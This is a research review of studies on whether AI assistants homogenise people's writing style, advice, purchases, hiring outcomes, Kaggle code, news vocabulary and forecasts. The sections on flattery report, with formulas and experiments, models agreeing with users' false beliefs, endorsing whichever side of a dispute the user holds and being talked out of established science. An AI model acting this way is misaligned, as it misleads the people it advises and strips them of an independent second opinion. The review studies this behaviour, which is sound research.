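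Suppose Ann would like to use contractions 80% of the time and Ben 20%, the assistant starts at 30%, and both writers have a conformity of 0.5. If the assistant learns from users' writing, with Ann's and Ben's counting equally, the equations give these long-run results:

| Assistant | Ann | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Shared, never retrained | 55% | 25% | 30 points |
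| Shared, retrained on both writers' text | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| Personal, learning two-thirds from its own user and one-third from both | 72.5% | 27.5% | 45 points |
| Personal, learning only from its own user | 80% | 20% | 60 points |

Retraining a shared assistant on its users' writing changes the style they move toward, but if everyone conforms equally, it doesn't make their styles any more alike. Personal assistants preserve more of the differences between users because each one partly adapts to its user. This applies only to style, so two users could keep their own ways of writing and still get the same ideas.

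These results depend on people having a preferred style that never changes. If Ann's and Ben's preferences drifted to match whatever each had written most recently, nothing would pull them back to their original styles. Any conformity above zero would then eventually bring both of them to the style of a fixed shared assistant. Padmakumar and He's finding that people's own phrases stayed varied fits a stable preference, but it covers only short sessions. The preliminary evidence that people's ideas remain more alike after they stop using AI suggests that preferences do change.

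Thejaswi and colleagues also let writers choose how much to conform to the assistant's style, which expresses Doshi and Hauser's social dilemma mathematically. Writers benefit from the clarity and polish of that style, lose something by departing from their own, and value being different from other writers. When one writer conforms, the others become less distinct, but the conforming writer doesn't take their loss into account.

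Suppose that for every writer the benefit has a weight of 3, and the cost and the value of being different each have a weight of 1. Each writer then chooses a conformity of 2/3, which shrinks the gaps between writers to a third of their original size. The best conformity for the group would be 1/2, which would only halve the gaps and leave everyone better off. If nobody valued being different, each writer's best choice would also be best for the group, and the convergence would be a useful common standard.

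## Studies of the advice chatbots give and its effect on choices

Advice could do more than writing help to make people's behavior alike, because people act on advice. This would require an assistant to give different people similar advice, those people to follow it, and their choices to end up closer together than they would have otherwise. The last condition can fail even when the first two hold. If an assistant persuades everyone to save an extra 5% of their income, for example, their savings rates stay as far apart as before.

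### One approach to many kinds of problem

Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, tested whether assistants change their approach to suit the problem. They took 1,280 personal situations from 14 kinds of advice forum on Reddit and compared replies that forum users had rated highly with replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A judge model sorted every reply into one of five approaches:

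| Label | Approach |
|---|---|
| Healer | Comforts, and helps the person see the situation realistically and decide |
| Stoic | Challenges, with the same respect for facts and for the person's own choice |
| Technician | Gives neutral, practical steps |
| Enabler | Comforts, but accepts unsupported claims or bypasses the person's judgment |
| Doomer | Challenges harshly and offers no way forward |

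The judge model classified 91.3% to 99.8% of each model's replies as Healer replies, compared with 46.2% of the human replies. The human replies were as varied as if they had been spread evenly across 3.87 approaches, while the equivalent figure for the models was between 1.01 and 1.45. Other judge models found gaps in the same direction, though of different sizes. Asking a second assistant would seldom have helped, because at these rates any two of the three models must both have reassured the person in more than 82% of situations.

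Healer replies are constructive, but the models gave them in nine cases out of ten, including to people who needed a challenge or a checklist. The study also compares single models with many different people, each of whom may have a favorite approach too. But the mix of human replies changed with the type of problem, and someone who posts on a forum can benefit from that variety.

To find where this habit comes from in training, Kumar and colleagues gave 1,652 situations to the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 checkpoints. The share of Healer replies was 26.9% in the base model, 70.2% after SFT, 78.2% after DPO and 74.0% in the finished Instruct model. Most of the shift came from SFT. Karouzos and colleagues, testing the same model family, also found that SFT accounted for most of the loss of diversity on open-ended requests. Reassurance rose according to all three judge models, but the overall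 range of approaches narrowed according to only one. The evidence that post-training made Olmo's replies more reassuring is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made them less varied.

### What happened when a model copied human advice

One way to widen the range of approaches is to train the model on human replies. Kumar and colleagues did this to Olmo Instruct in three ways, and the range rose from the equivalent of 2.33 approaches to between 4.08 and 4.40, compared with 4.08 for humans, but the content got worse. When the human reply was a constructive challenge, 57% to 68% of the trained models' replies were harsh and offered no way forward. When the human reply was supportive, 27% to 31% of the models' were Enabler replies, compared with 12.5% for Instruct.

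The team then had 178 people experienced in giving advice rank the replies without knowing which model wrote them. These raters ranked each imitation model above Instruct only about a quarter of the time, both for what the person would want to hear now and for what would help in the longer term. On seven-point scales, they scored the imitation models' replies about 1.5 points lower than Instruct's for truth and accountability, and more than a point higher for potential harm. Variety alone is therefore a poor goal for training, because a model can reach the human level of variety by giving replies that are unhelpful in more varied ways.

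Sampling more replies from Instruct did not solve the problem either. With six attempts at each situation, at least one reply took the right approach in 97.2% of situations where the person needed support, but in only 7.9% of those where the person needed a challenge. Hints taken from the human reply roughly tripled the 7.9% figure, so the model could write constructive challenges but rarely did so without hints.

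That result suggested a recipe with two steps. First, Instruct wrote several replies to each situation, half of them with a hint from the human reply, and the team trained it on whichever came closest to the human's approach. The model learned from its own wording, and the human reply only guided the choice. Second, reinforcement learning rewarded replies that a judge model scored highly for quality, without reference to the human reply. Two judge models then estimated how often each version pushed back:

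| Training | Pushed back when the situation called for it | Pushed back when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating human replies | 52.6% to 55.5% | 11.5% to 14.5% |
| First step only | 39.5% | 4.5% |
| Both steps | 51.0% | 6.4% |

The two-step model challenged people nearly as often as the imitation models did when a challenge was warranted, and it made about half as many misplaced challenges. It still took the same approach as the human reply only 40.7% of the time, after correction for unconstructive replies.

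In a second blind study with 159 people, raters placed the two-step model above Instruct 56.3% of the time for longer-term help and 49.5% of the time for immediate preference. Ordinary preference data is closer to a measure of immediate preference, which may be why standard training does not produce this kind of advice. But raters also scored the two-step model's replies 0.21 points higher for potential harm on a seven-point scale, whereas the judge models had predicted less harm. The raters were judging advice to other people, and nobody followed up with the people who had asked for it, so it isn't known whether the raters or the judge models were right about harm.

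The finished Instruct model also seems to hold information about when to challenge a user that its replies don't reflect. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity before it replied identified 75% of the situations that called for a challenge, but the model's replies challenged constructively in only 5% of them. Many of these situations are easy to spot from their wording, so the classifier's success doesn't prove that the model uses the information. The result does differ from Dierking and colleagues' experiment, in which one-sided training weakened both a model's steerability and its ability to identify the right answer.

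### A shared rule that gives different answers

Assistants can also give people opposite advice by following the same rule, such as favoring the status quo. Wynes, Shah and Milardović found a case of this in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (*Environmental Research Communications*, 2026). ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one pair of prompts. In the first, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%, and the chatbot advises against it. In the second, the pause is already policy and the staffer asks about repealing it, and the same chatbot advises keeping it.

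The researchers wrote 24 such dilemmas about animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedom and equality. They ran each at every trade-off size from 1% to 100%, once as a new plan and once as an existing one. Six chatbots gave 28,800 answers in total. They recommended going ahead about 70% of the time if the plan already existed and about 34% of the time if it was new. Differences between chatbots explained only 6.2% of the variation, so all six largely shared this lean toward existing plans.

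A tendency to answer "no" might produce some of this. In the turbine example, "no" is the cautious answer to both questions. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes an experiment in which models, unlike people, leaned toward "no" even when the question was reworded so that "yes" meant what "no" had meant before. The models were also more likely than people to endorse doing nothing, so their preference for inaction is probably not just a copy of ordinary human caution.

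According to ScholarPeer, advice on recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of the bias. Advice on cars was mixed. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) explains that chatbots recommended electric vehicles more often to people who said they lived in Norway, where such cars are common, than to people in Canada, but that in both countries they did so less often than buyers were already choosing them. Such advice could therefore slow change in both countries while preserving the differences between them.

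*Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok divide up welfare budgets for Spain and Germany, and all four distorted the real structure of spending in a similar way. The paper attributes this to training data, in which housing and youth unemployment get far more attention than pensions and healthcare, rather than to any particular alignment method. The explanation is reasonable, but agreement among models that have already been aligned can't confirm it.

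### Financial advice depends on who asks and how

Most tests of advice use prompts that researchers wrote. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, instead had 1,000 American adults write their own prompts describing their finances and asking an assistant about spending and investing. The team sent the prompts to GPT-5.2, had another model convert the answers into amounts, and simulated what would happen to people who followed the advice every year of their lives. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

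Following the advice would make households more alike. Nearly everyone would own stocks, mostly through diversified funds, and the share of their money in stocks would decline after age 45. Virtually everyone would have more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, whereas many of the people surveyed had saved little at any age. These are all recommendations of standard economic theory, so the convergence would mostly be an improvement.

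The advice also had common faults. It favored round numbers and fixed rules for retirement withdrawals, and it led people who had lost a job to cut spending sharply even when they had enough savings to avoid it. If many households followed the advice on job loss in a recession, they would all cut spending at once. A more detailed prompt written by the researchers reduced the reliance on simple rules, so some of these faults come from how people ask.

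Differences between users also persisted. Average wealth at age 60 was around 5% higher in simulations that used prompts from men, people with high financial literacy or people who had already used AI for financial guidance. To see why men were advised to hold more stocks, Choukhmane and colleagues took prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender and randomly added labels such as "I am a man". About two-thirds of the gap remained when men's and women's prompts carried the same label, so that part came from what they had written. The other third came from the model's response to the label. Labels for race made essentially no difference.

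An assistant can therefore push everyone toward the same broad plan, even though its advice still varies with how well they ask for help. The study does not show how far households would converge, because it assumes they follow all the advice. Real users might follow the advice on saving but ignore it on stocks, or stop following it after a month.

### When an agent makes the choice

AI agents choose on a user's behalf, so their effect on choices doesn't depend on whether the user follows advice. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) studied such agents in *The Basic B**** Effect*. They distinguished whether a person's choices shift toward more popular options from whether that person's own choices cover a narrower range.

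The first study used old Facebook records from 1,000 Americans. For each user, GPT-4o chose one page from each of 50 pairs of pages the user followed. A generic agent received no information about the user, while a personalized agent received their age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts. The baseline was a random pick from each pair. In the second study, 348 people each chose 10 to 15 items from catalogs of 150 films, books or podcasts, and agents chose the same number from the same catalogs. The personalized agent received a summary of the person's ChatGPT history.

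The table gives the agents' effects in standard deviations relative to the human baseline:

| | Generic agent | Personalized agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Facebook pages** | | |
| How unusual the choices were | −0.21 | −0.08 |
| One person's range of topics | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| Range of personalities among the pages' followers | +0.12 | −0.09 |
| **Films, books and podcasts** | | |
| How unusual the choices were | −2.20 | +0.74 |
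| One person's range of topics | +0.29 | No clear difference |
| Range of content | +0.29 | −0.18 |

Personalization clearly reduced the agents' tendency to choose popular options, and in the second study it more than reversed that tendency. But it also narrowed the range of choices for each person, since an agent that knows someone likes thrillers can keep picking thrillers. The effects on popularity were much larger in the second study partly because the agents could choose from a whole catalog, whereas in the first they could only pick pages that the person already liked.

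"Unusual" here means unpopular with the general public, not different from what other users choose. An agent that recommended the same obscure film to everyone would score well on this measure. The results for personalized agents therefore don't show whether their users would become more alike. Matz and colleagues also found that people with unusual tastes mostly did not get more unusual picks from their agents than others did, except when the agent had seen the person's actual choices in the same catalog. Yet agents with that information lowered both unusualness and range further, as did agents that picked items one at a time instead of all together.

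When participants made their own choices from catalogs, having ChatGPT sort the items made almost no difference to how unusual or varied those choices were. Some participants saw the items in random order, while others saw them sorted by ChatGPT, either generically or to suit them. All 150 items remained available. This suggests that letting an agent choose has a much greater effect than letting it sort the options, though the study tested only one kind of recommendation, and people can browse a catalog in a way they can't browse a chatbot's single answer.

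### Influence without detectable convergence

People can also absorb an assistant's priorities when it recommends nothing. In Rahman, Sadek and Desai's *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 200 American adults each wrote advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner wants to stay, and filled in a questionnaire about their values after each one. They had help from AI only on the second dilemma. Three groups of 50 discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were told to help them think but not to recommend anything. A fourth group read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

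Compared with the readers, all three chat groups shifted toward personal goals such as achievement and away from social ones such as caring for others. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, and was in nearly the same direction for all three models. It had almost disappeared by the third round. Participants also repeated phrases and ideas from their own conversations in the advice they wrote, even though they could not paste text.

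Rahman and colleagues nonetheless detected no convergence in people's values or their advice. This is compatible with a shared shift in priorities, because people who all shift by the same amount stay as far apart as before. Each conversation also developed differently, so echoing it could preserve differences between people even as their priorities moved the same way.

The experiment could easily have missed some convergence. The researchers compared each person's advice only with advice from others in the same group who had the same dilemma, which left about 17 people per comparison. They acknowledge that a sample large enough to detect a change in averages can be too small to detect a change in spread. The comparison group had also read identical AI text, which may have made its advice more uniform than advice written with no AI at all. The result therefore doesn't contradict the small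 average increase in similarity that de Rooij and Biskjaer found across creative tasks.

### Flattery as a shared fault

Research on sycophancy seems to conflict with the idea that assistants advise everyone alike, because an assistant that agrees with its users will give opposite advice to people with opposite views. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites work by Cheng and colleagues in which models endorsed either side of a moral conflict, depending on whose perspective they were given. In *Greener Than Humans?* (2026), models' environmental attitudes did not vary systematically with the models' origin, but their answers shifted to match the user's stated ideology.

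Advice can vary in content and still share the same fault, which mostly resolves the apparent conflict between varied advice and correlated errors. If 100 people are evenly split over whether to confront a colleague, and several assistants always endorse the user's inclination, each assistant will tell half of them to do it and half not to, which is as varied as its advice could be. But anyone who asks a second assistant will get the same answer, which adds nothing to what they already thought. Tests that send every model one neutral prompt cannot detect this sameness, because it appears only when users reveal what they think.

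Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how preference tuning can produce it. They consider users who state a false belief and sort the possible replies into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it. From the solution for an ideally tuned model, it follows that

odds of endorsing after tuning = odds before × M(endorsing) / M(correcting)

where M is the average of e^(reward / beta) over the starting model's replies of that kind. Sycophancy rises whenever M is larger for endorsing replies. With weak tuning, that is the case if endorsing replies simply have the higher average reward, which can happen if raters tend to prefer replies that agree with the user.

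Even a slight preference among raters for replies that endorse a user's false belief can have a large effect, because tuning amplifies it. If raters choose the endorsing reply 55% of the time and beta is 0.1, a model that endorsed the false belief 30% of the time before tuning would endorse it 76% of the time afterward. Two companies' models that started this way and otherwise answer independently would both endorse it 58% of the time, up from 9%. Each user would lose most of the value of a second opinion, even if users held different false beliefs.

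The effect also depends on the starting model and is strongest when that model is unsure. If it endorses the belief only 1% of the time, the same tuning raises that to just 7%. When tuning is strong, average rewards can also be a poor guide to its effect. For example, correcting replies might all score 0.5, while 90% of endorsing replies score 0.3 and the other 10%, which are especially charming, score 1. Endorsing replies then score lower on average, and tuning with a beta of 1 reduces their share from 30% to 28%. But stronger tuning, with a beta of 0.1, favors the charming replies so heavily that the endorsing share rises to 87%. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps in favor of agreement were common and pushed behavior in the predicted direction.

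But assistants don't always give way. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) gives an example in which Grok 4.6 opposed large-scale cancellation of student debt in almost the same words whether the user leaned for or against it. In another, Claude Sonnet 5 openly resisted a user who was inclined to exploit a competitor's secrets. A model may therefore give everyone the same opinion on questions where it has a firm position, while agreeing with each user on others. Models can also give way on facts. A study by UNESCO and University College London, reported in BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026), found that users could quickly talk popular models out of established climate science.

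Reducing flattery would not by itself produce better advice. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted Olmo's internal activity to make it less sycophantic, the rate at which it pushed back in situations that called for it rose only from 16% to 20%.

The effect on decisions is also milder than many people fear. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, chatting with a sycophantic chatbot brought participants with opposite leanings closer together, although 82.3% of 249 researchers the team surveyed had predicted that the advice would drive people apart. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported what the user was already inclined to do, and it gave 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones. Together these figures imply that it still raised nearly half of the opposing arguments.

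Participants may have discounted the chatbot's flattery. Someone who expects an adviser to shift every estimate ten points toward the user's own view can shift it back. This explanation fits two other findings. People who used AI less than weekly converged less, perhaps because they had not learned to discount its praise. A version of the chatbot instructed to flatter more, which was 59 points more likely to mention supporting arguments, also produced less convergence, though people who used it still ended up no further apart than those who had no chat. Participants found that version less useful and less enjoyable. The team also sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. The ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

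These decisions were mostly economic tasks, such as dividing money or forecasting stock prices, and each involved one short conversation. Quarrels and breakups may be different, because users choose what to tell the assistant about the other person. Conlon and Schwardmann cite an experiment in which people who talked to a deliberately sycophantic AI were less willing to repair a past conflict than people who talked to a deliberately critical one. The experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show whether an ordinary assistant makes people less willing to repair a conflict than they would be on their own.

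## Records from hiring software, published text and forecasts

Records of real use, often spanning several years, cover employers, programmers, journalists and forecasters who decided for themselves whether and how to use AI. Unlike in an experiment, nobody assigned the AI at random, so a change that coincides with its arrival may have another cause.

### Commercial services that failed on the same cases

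The method used for the largest hiring record comes from an earlier test of commercial software. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined services that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and others sold for recognizing spoken commands, facial expressions and the sentiment of a text. For each of 11 datasets, it compared how often three services all failed with how often they would all fail if their failures were independent.

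On one set of recordings, the three services were wrong 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of the time. If their errors were independent, all three would have been wrong together 2.7% of the time (the product of these rates), but this happened 12.9% of the time. Shared failures exceeded the independent rate on every dataset, and improvements did little to reduce them. When one service improved, cases that both its rivals had failed on made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed, but only about 10% of those it did fix.

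Some cases are harder than others, which explains part of this. In a separate test on 656 images of skin lesions, two dermatologists' errors coincided more than those of two AI models. On the images that both dermatologists judged correctly, the models failed together about as often as they would if their errors were independent. Difficulty alone could explain the pattern in the commercial services only if about a quarter of the cases were roughly 3.5 times as hard as average. Toups and colleagues consider that extreme and suspect that shared data and methods also contribute, but the companies had disclosed too little for them to check.

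### How pymetrics screened applicants

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* applies the same comparison to real job applications. Pymetrics, which sold screening software to employers, gave the research team records of 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people, made between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers in finance, manufacturing, technology and other industries.

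The software assessed applicants through 12 or 16 short online games, rather than their résumés. The games were meant to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. In Smith's *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (2026), an interview with the study's authors, Sarah Bana describes a game that measures risk tolerance by having players pop balloons.

For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in the company's database. The classifier gave every applicant a score from 0 to 1. The research team counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation, and on average the classifiers recommended 58.2% of applicants for a position.

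The team treats the other 41.8% as rejections because a typical position drew about 2,400 applications, too many for people to review. This assumption is reasonable but not certain, since some employers saw three or five grades instead of a yes or no, and the records don't include interviews or hires.

The models were small classifiers trained on gameplay, not language models, and had no preference tuning. The study is therefore evidence about monoculture, but not about whether preference tuning makes models more alike.

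The monoculture was also only partial. There were 555 models, of which 42 served more than one employer, although the trade publication HR Dive reported that one algorithm screened applicants for all the positions. Few people applied to two employers that shared a model. More often, different models scored the same person on the same evidence, because 12 of the games were common to all positions and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days.

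### Racial disparities that totals hide

U.S. regulators compare how often a hiring process selects people from different groups, using

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

Under the four-fifths rule, a process has an adverse impact on a group if this ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant. Adverse impact can prompt an investigation but is not illegal in itself.

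Across all positions combined, the classifiers recommended 52.5% of Black applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The lowest ratio among these groups is 52.5 / 58.3, or 0.90, which passes. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a similar result.

However, the rule is meant for one job at a time, and a total can conceal what happens in each. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the study's authors, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented figures, and equal numbers of Black and white applicants for each job, the result could look like this:

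| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black rate / white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70% | 60% | 1.17 |
| Finance | 35% | 55% | 0.64 |
| Both together | 52.5% | 57.5% | 0.91 |

An average can obscure large disparities in some positions even if opposite disparities in others don't offset them. If a tenth of positions had a ratio of 0.6 and the rest had 0.93, the average would be about 0.90.

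When the team tested each position with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race, it found adverse impact mainly against Black and Asian applicants:

| Group | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Group's applications that went to them | Group's applicants who applied to at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 10.62% | 25.87% | 30.70% |
| Asian | 883 | 5.32% | 14.74% | 18.53% |
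| Hispanic | 748 | 0.80% | 1.56% | 2.03% |
| White | 877 | 0.46% | 0.82% | 1.09% |

Stanford HAI gives 26% and 15% as shares of Black and Asian applicants, but they are shares of applications.

If the classifiers had recommended Black applicants for the affected positions as often as the most-recommended group, another 11,513 of the 39,986 applications from Black applicants (29%) would have gone forward. For Asian applicants, the figure is 25%.

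Testing hundreds of positions will flag some by chance, so the team applied a statistical correction. Without it, the shares of positions with adverse impact would be 17.6% for Black applicants and 8.5% for Asian applicants. The same procedure flagged fewer than 1% of positions for Hispanic or white applicants, so chance probably explains little of the result. A more serious limitation is that only about 40% of applicants reported their race. The applicants also came from many countries, with London the most common city, so racial groups applying for the same position may have differed in nationality.

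The cause of the disparities is unknown. Bana told Smith that behavior in the games may stand in for race, and that the employees whose gameplay served as the model were probably not diverse. The company tried to remove bias from each classifier during development, so its checks may not have held for later applicants. Harver, which now owns the company, did not respond to Lichtenberg's questions for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026). The researchers' summary for Stanford HAI goes too far in stating that such tools increase racial bias, because the study doesn't compare the tools' choices with those the same employers would have made without them.

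### Rejection from every position

Of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, 10% got no recommendation. Of the 522 who applied to ten, 4% got none. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. The team's baseline uses each position's actual rejection rate, and systemic exclusion exceeded that baseline at every number of applications. The result for four applications is more reliable than the result for ten, because 4% of 522 is only about 20 people.

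Another measure of the excess is the number of independent applications that would carry the same risk. Four applications were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, and ten were equivalent to about 3.7. Kim and colleagues found a similar loss in a simulated job market, where 20 firms using randomly chosen models were equivalent to only five or six independent firms.

Part of the excess could come from who keeps applying. Someone who gets an offer has little reason to send more applications, so people who apply ten times may include many whom earlier employers rejected. To avoid this problem, the researchers ran a simulation in which they set the number of applications themselves. At their request, pymetrics scored 939 randomly chosen applicants with 495 of its models.

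Every applicant got recommendations from at least 52 of the 495 models. Because nobody applies everywhere, the team also limited each person to models that had screened someone with an overlapping set of applications, which left an average of 145 models per person. Applicants then needed 25 randomly chosen applications for the exclusion rate to fall below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models had decided independently. Someone whom only 52 of the 495 models would recommend has about a one-in-three chance of getting no recommendations from ten random applications, and about a 6% chance with 25.

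The simulation doesn't show whether the classifiers shared a mistake. Suppose half of all applicants have an 80% chance of a recommendation at any position, the other half have a 36% chance, and the decisions are otherwise independent. The average is still 58%, but 8.5% of people who apply to four positions get no recommendations. The agreement between decisions reflects merit if the first group would do the jobs better, but it is a correlated error if they are only better at the games. The team couldn't tell which was true because it had no measure of applicants' ability.

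The team checked whether this much agreement is normal in hiring using an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large U.S. companies between 2019 and 2021. The results were consistent with independent decisions. Among applicants with four applications, 28.9% got no callback, compared with a predicted 33.3%, and the overall pattern did not differ significantly from the prediction.

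The team suggests that excess rejection may therefore be distinctive of screening by a single vendor. The comparison only weakly supports that idea, because Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ways that would lead even unconnected employers to agree. A fairer test would follow real people who applied to employers that use different vendors.

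### Code that looks alike but works differently

Kaggle hosts data science competitions in which people try to build the most accurate prediction program for a given dataset, and many publish their code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) analyzed 61,565 public submissions to 285 competitions from 2019 to mid-2026. Comparing submissions only within a competition keeps the task the same, which is rarely possible with stories or news articles.

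The most striking change concerns a number that hardly matters. Programs that use randomness often start from a fixed number, called a seed, so that others can reproduce the results. Any number will do, but programmers have long favored 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among submissions that set a seed, about 42% used 42 when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and 91.9% did by May 2026. The share had been growing by about 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT and grew by about 1.2 afterward. (The paper's text gives 0.92 for the later rate, but its regression table shows that this is how much the rate increased.)

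Burtch then removed seeds and comments from the code and measured similarity in two ways. The first compares words and symbols, giving more weight to rarer ones. The second uses an embedding model built to find code that does a similar job. To check that the two measures capture different things, Burtch wrote 25 test programs by combining five methods with five styles of naming variables. The first measure grouped the programs by naming style, and the second grouped them by method.

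For each measure, Burtch calculated the average distance between submissions and an effective number of independent ways in which they varied:

| | Wording | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance when ChatGPT appeared | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Change in its monthly trend afterward | −0.0017 | −0.0007 (not significant) |
| Effective number when ChatGPT appeared | 33.5 | 25.2 |
| Change in its monthly trend afterward | −0.16 | +0.04 (not significant) |

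By May 2026, the change in trend had reduced the average distance in wording by about 0.07. The finding of no decline in approach is less certain than the paper's summary suggests. The 95% confidence interval for its average distance runs from −0.0021 to +0.0006 a month, so a decline as large as the one in wording remains possible. The effective number is stronger evidence because its interval rules out any decline greater than about 0.02 a month. A second embedding model also showed no decline in either measure.

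Submissions from people who had competed before ChatGPT also became more like other people's in wording but not in approach, so an influx of beginners relying on AI can't explain the result. Code with comments that looked AI-written was more likely than other code to use 42, even when Burtch compared submissions by the same person and accounted for differences between competitions.

Competitions with a larger share of such comments also had more similar wording. A share ten percentage points higher was associated with a distance lower by 0.017 in wording and 0.009 in approach. The difference in approach was statistically significant, so this test does give some evidence that AI narrows approaches too.

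Burtch's explanation is that people specify what they care about and leave the rest to the assistant. A competitor may ask for a particular learning algorithm without mentioning the seed or how to load the data. Consistent with this, variable names and routine functions became more alike, whereas calls to machine learning algorithms did not. If this explanation is right, people who ask an assistant what to do, and not just how to carry out a plan, delegate the approach as well, so their work could lose more variety.

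Burtch argues that earlier research often mistook similar wording for similar ideas. That criticism applies less to Padmakumar and He, who measured essays' key points separately and found that writers using InstructGPT produced fewer distinct ones. Incentives may explain the different results. Kaggle's rankings reward competitors for finding something others have missed, which is the kind of pressure toward variety that Raghavan's model predicts. The essay writers gained nothing by being different.

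Similarity among submissions may still hurt results on Kaggle. Competitors see their scores on one part of the test data during the contest, and a hidden part decides the winner. Across 129 competitions, scores fell more from the public part to the hidden part where published submissions were more alike, and severe drops were about twice as common in the most uniform competitions. However, most of the variation in similarity came from differences between tasks, so the drops can't be attributed to AI. The published code may also be unrepresentative because programmers choose what to publish, although Burtch found no change in publication rates that would explain the main results.

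### AI's favorite words in the news

Records of ordinary prose cover far more writers, but the measures are cruder. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, first identified words that GPT-4.1 mini overuses. Juzek gave the model the first half of each of up to 100,000 news sentences per language and compared its endings with the originals. In English, some form of the verb "emphasize" appeared near the start of 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the human ones.

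Verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" were among the 200 most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, nouns for importance in 20 and adjectives such as "innovative" in 18. Juzek suggested that preferences learned mainly from English text or English feedback may carry over to other languages, but did not compare models before and after tuning. Models from different companies overused only some of the same words. Rankings of overused English words had a correlation of 0.85 between GPT and Claude Haiku, but 0.46 between GPT and Gemini.

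Juzek then counted how often the 20 words that the model overused most in each language appeared in real news. From 2020–2021 to 2023–2024, their frequency rose by an average of 15.1%, while the frequency of comparison words, which the model used about as often as people did, fell by 4.5%. The overused words became more frequent in 26 languages and less frequent in eight. The changes ranged from an 88.9% increase in Romanian to a 33.2% decrease in Persian, with a 25.5% increase in English.

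The samples were so large that all of these changes were statistically significant, including the decreases, so significance is weak evidence that AI was responsible. The collection's mix of news sites also changed over time, and Juzek did not know which site each sentence came from. Some of the words were already slowly becoming more common before ChatGPT, though their use grew faster after 2022.

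Even if AI caused the increase, word counts can't show whether journalists used it to write, picked up its vocabulary from reading or worked alongside sites that published machine-written text. They also can't show that articles became more alike in what they argued, since two writers can both use the word "emphasize" and reach opposite conclusions. Juzek also cautions that shared favorite words don't mean the languages are becoming more similar.

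Writers can become more alike even as some of them use a more varied vocabulary. In an experiment with Indian and American writers, Agarwal and colleagues found that AI suggestions increased the share of distinct words in the Indian participants' essays. This brought those essays closer to the American ones, whose variety of words did not change.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) tracks how much writing style varies from one text to another in 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 computer science abstracts. Burtch cites it as evidence of declining variety in all three. The evidence that AI has made local news more uniform in style remains weak, however, because a test of whether growing AI use helped predict later changes in variety was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

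### Forecasts before and after ChatGPT

Metaculus questions have definite outcomes, so the site's records allow a more direct test of whether people adopt AI's errors. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors, with 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude and about 0.75 between Gemini and each of the other two. All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points.

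The models may have remembered some outcomes from their training data, since Spiro questioned them after the events. Excluding the 27% of questions that all three models got right with extreme confidence barely changed the correlation, which was then 0.78. Spiro contrasts this with figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. But the shared outcomes raise the correlation in Spiro's measure, so a fair comparison would need individual people's errors on the same questions.

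To check whether the models had influenced people, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 with its first after January 2023 on the 179 questions that spanned ChatGPT's launch. After accounting for movement toward the actual outcome, the estimated pull toward the models was 0.023, so the crowd would move up about 0.9 points if the models' forecast was 40 points above its own. The 95% confidence interval includes zero, but its upper limit of 0.073 would mean a move of about 2.9 points. The spread of the crowd's forecasts across questions also did not change significantly.

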